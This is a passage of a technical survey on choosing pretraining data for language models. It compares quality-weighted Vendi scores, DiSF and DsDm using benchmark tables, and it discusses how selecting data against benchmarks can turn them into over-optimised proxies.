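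Nguyen and Dieng's quality-weighted Vendi score combines quality and diversity more directly, by multiplying a set's Vendi score by its average quality. Diversity scores tend to favour garbled or odd examples, and the quality weighting addresses this.

The invented pool of 100 examples from the discussion of diversity scores shows how this works. If every group example has a quality of 1 and every noise example has a quality of 0.1, the six noise examples, which had the maximum Vendi score of 6, now score 0.6. The highest-scoring of the six subsets compared there now has one example from each group and three noise examples. It scores 2.9, although half of it is noise. The clean subset, with two examples from each group, scores only 2.4. It scores highest if the developer gives quality more weight, for instance by cubing the average quality before multiplying it by the Vendi score.

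Nguyen and Dieng tried the score on problems such as searching for new drugs and materials, and made 70% to 170% more "effective discoveries" than other methods. In the searches for valuable items, they measured success by the Vendi score of the items found. These trials are weak evidence about training data because the proxy was so close to the target.

The Spokes experiments tested the weighted score in pretraining, where combining quality and diversity did better than using either alone. Lee and colleagues chose the weight by looking for a selection that overlapped substantially with both the quality-only and the diversity-only selections (69% and 65% on DCLM). They did not train models to choose the weight, so another weight might work better. The weighted score is also still affected by the quality classifier's mistakes.

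Fan and colleagues also optimised quality and diversity scores together. Optimising diversity alone had sharply lowered the quality scores. They selected about a tenth of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. On 12 tasks, their selection improved average performance by 2.6% over unselected FineWeb, but by only 0.7% over the best rival dataset.

### Diversity in place of similarity to good text

Selecting text that a classifier rates as similar to Wikipedia or books can make a training set too narrow. Fan, Du and colleagues called this a "diversity dilemma" in *Combatting Dimensional Collapse in LLM Pre-Training Data via Diversified File Selection* (ICLR 2025). The embeddings of the documents that such methods ranked highest varied mostly along a few directions.

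Their remedy, DiSF, ignores quality and chooses files whose embeddings spread more evenly over all directions. It minimises the sum of the squared eigenvalues of the embeddings' covariance matrix, which is close to maximising the Vendi score at q = 2. Each method kept 1.5% of SlimPajama, a deduplicated collection of 590 million files. The table shows the results for models with 1.1 billion parameters trained on 50 billion tokens. DSIR matches short word sequences in reference text, here Wikipedia and books.

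| Selection method | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | PIQA | Average of seven tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 18.2 | 34.7 | 67.3 | 42.9 |
| DSIR | 20.0 | 30.4 | 64.2 | 41.8 |
| QuRating, writing style | 20.8 | 35.0 | 63.3 | 43.4 |
| QuRating, all four criteria | 21.2 | 36.5 | 67.0 | 44.8 |
| DiSF | 20.0 | 37.3 | 69.0 | 45.2 |

DSIR improved results on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, but lowered them so much on other tasks that its average was below that of random selection. DiSF's lead over selection by all four QuRating criteria is small. That lead also depends on the embedding model, which is the new proxy. Replacing that model lowered DiSF's average to 44.4 or 43.9.

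DiSF selects files using a spectral score and worked while keeping only 1.5% of the pool, so strict selection alone cannot explain why spectral scores failed on ImageNet. However, DiSF optimises its score only lightly, because it picks about 15 files from each batch of 1,024 and doesn't compare files across batches.

Even so, DiSF had a peak when Fan, Du and colleagues varied the share of files kept to train a 120-million-parameter model, again on 50 billion tokens.

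| Share of files kept | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 25% | 40.1 |
| 10% | 40.5 |
| 3% | 41.2 |
| 1.5% | 40.6 |
| 1% | 39.8 |
| 0.5% | 38.7 |

Stricter selection helped down to 3% of the text and then hurt. Repetition could be responsible for the decline, since the model made between two and three passes over the selected text at 3% and roughly 17 at 0.5%. This is hard to rule out because the published curve includes a random selection for comparison only at 1.5%.

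### Estimating each example's effect

Engstrom, Feldmann and Madry (2024), in *DSDM*, also found that similarity to good text could be worse than random selection. They replaced it with an estimate of how much each training example helps on chosen target tasks. The estimate assumes that the effects add up:

predicted loss on the target tasks = Σᵢ θᵢ, for all examples i in the subset.

A lower θᵢ means example i helps more, so the method, DsDm, keeps the k examples with the lowest values. To estimate θ, the researchers computed the gradient of every example in the pool on four 125-million-parameter models.

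They selected training data from C4, using LAMBADA, SQuAD reading comprehension questions and questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy* as targets. They then trained models with 1.3 billion parameters and tested them on 15 other benchmarks. These averages come from the published scores.

| Selection method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random | 36.3 |
| Classifier for Wikipedia, books and OpenWebText | 35.6 |
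| DSIR, same reference text | 35.2 |
| DsDm | 38.3 |
| Random, twice the compute | 38.3 |

DsDm addresses misranking by measuring usefulness more directly than human judgements of quality do. The text it chose often looked poor. Its selections for SQuAD included an advertisement for sofas and a dictionary page that repeated nearly the same sentence many times. The similarity methods chose much cleaner text, but models trained on it did no better than models trained on random text.

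The additive formula does not account for similarity between pages, so two copies of a helpful page each get the same θ. In a test on single target tasks, Engstrom and colleagues still found that stricter selection by θ kept improving performance on the target. The choice of target tasks is crucial because the new proxy is the estimated effect on those tasks.

### When the benchmark becomes the proxy

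Developers want a model that does well on whatever users ask, and benchmarks only approximate that, so selecting data to raise benchmark scores can over-optimise the benchmarks. When Engstrom et al. targeted LAMBADA alone, accuracy on world-knowledge questions was lower than with random selection. When they used all three targets, most of the gains were on reading comprehension and world knowledge, the kinds of task they had targeted, while HellaSwag fell by 2.6 points. He et al. avoided optimising ODiS for benchmarks because doing so risks bias towards particular tasks.

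Liu and colleagues tested a version of QuaDMix that minimises loss on the training questions of five benchmarks. Average accuracy across nine tests, including those five, rose from 39.0 to 39.5. The other four tests also improved by about half a point, so this trial shows no sign of over-optimisation. The score on HellaSwag, one of the five targets, fell slightly even though the statistical model had predicted an improvement. By contrast, text that Mizrahi and colleagues matched to target benchmarks did not help a large model on other benchmarks.

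A developer can guard against this by testing on benchmarks that are unlike the targets and aren't used in any decision about the data. If the developer compares many selection methods on these benchmarks and keeps the winner, the benchmarks become a proxy too.
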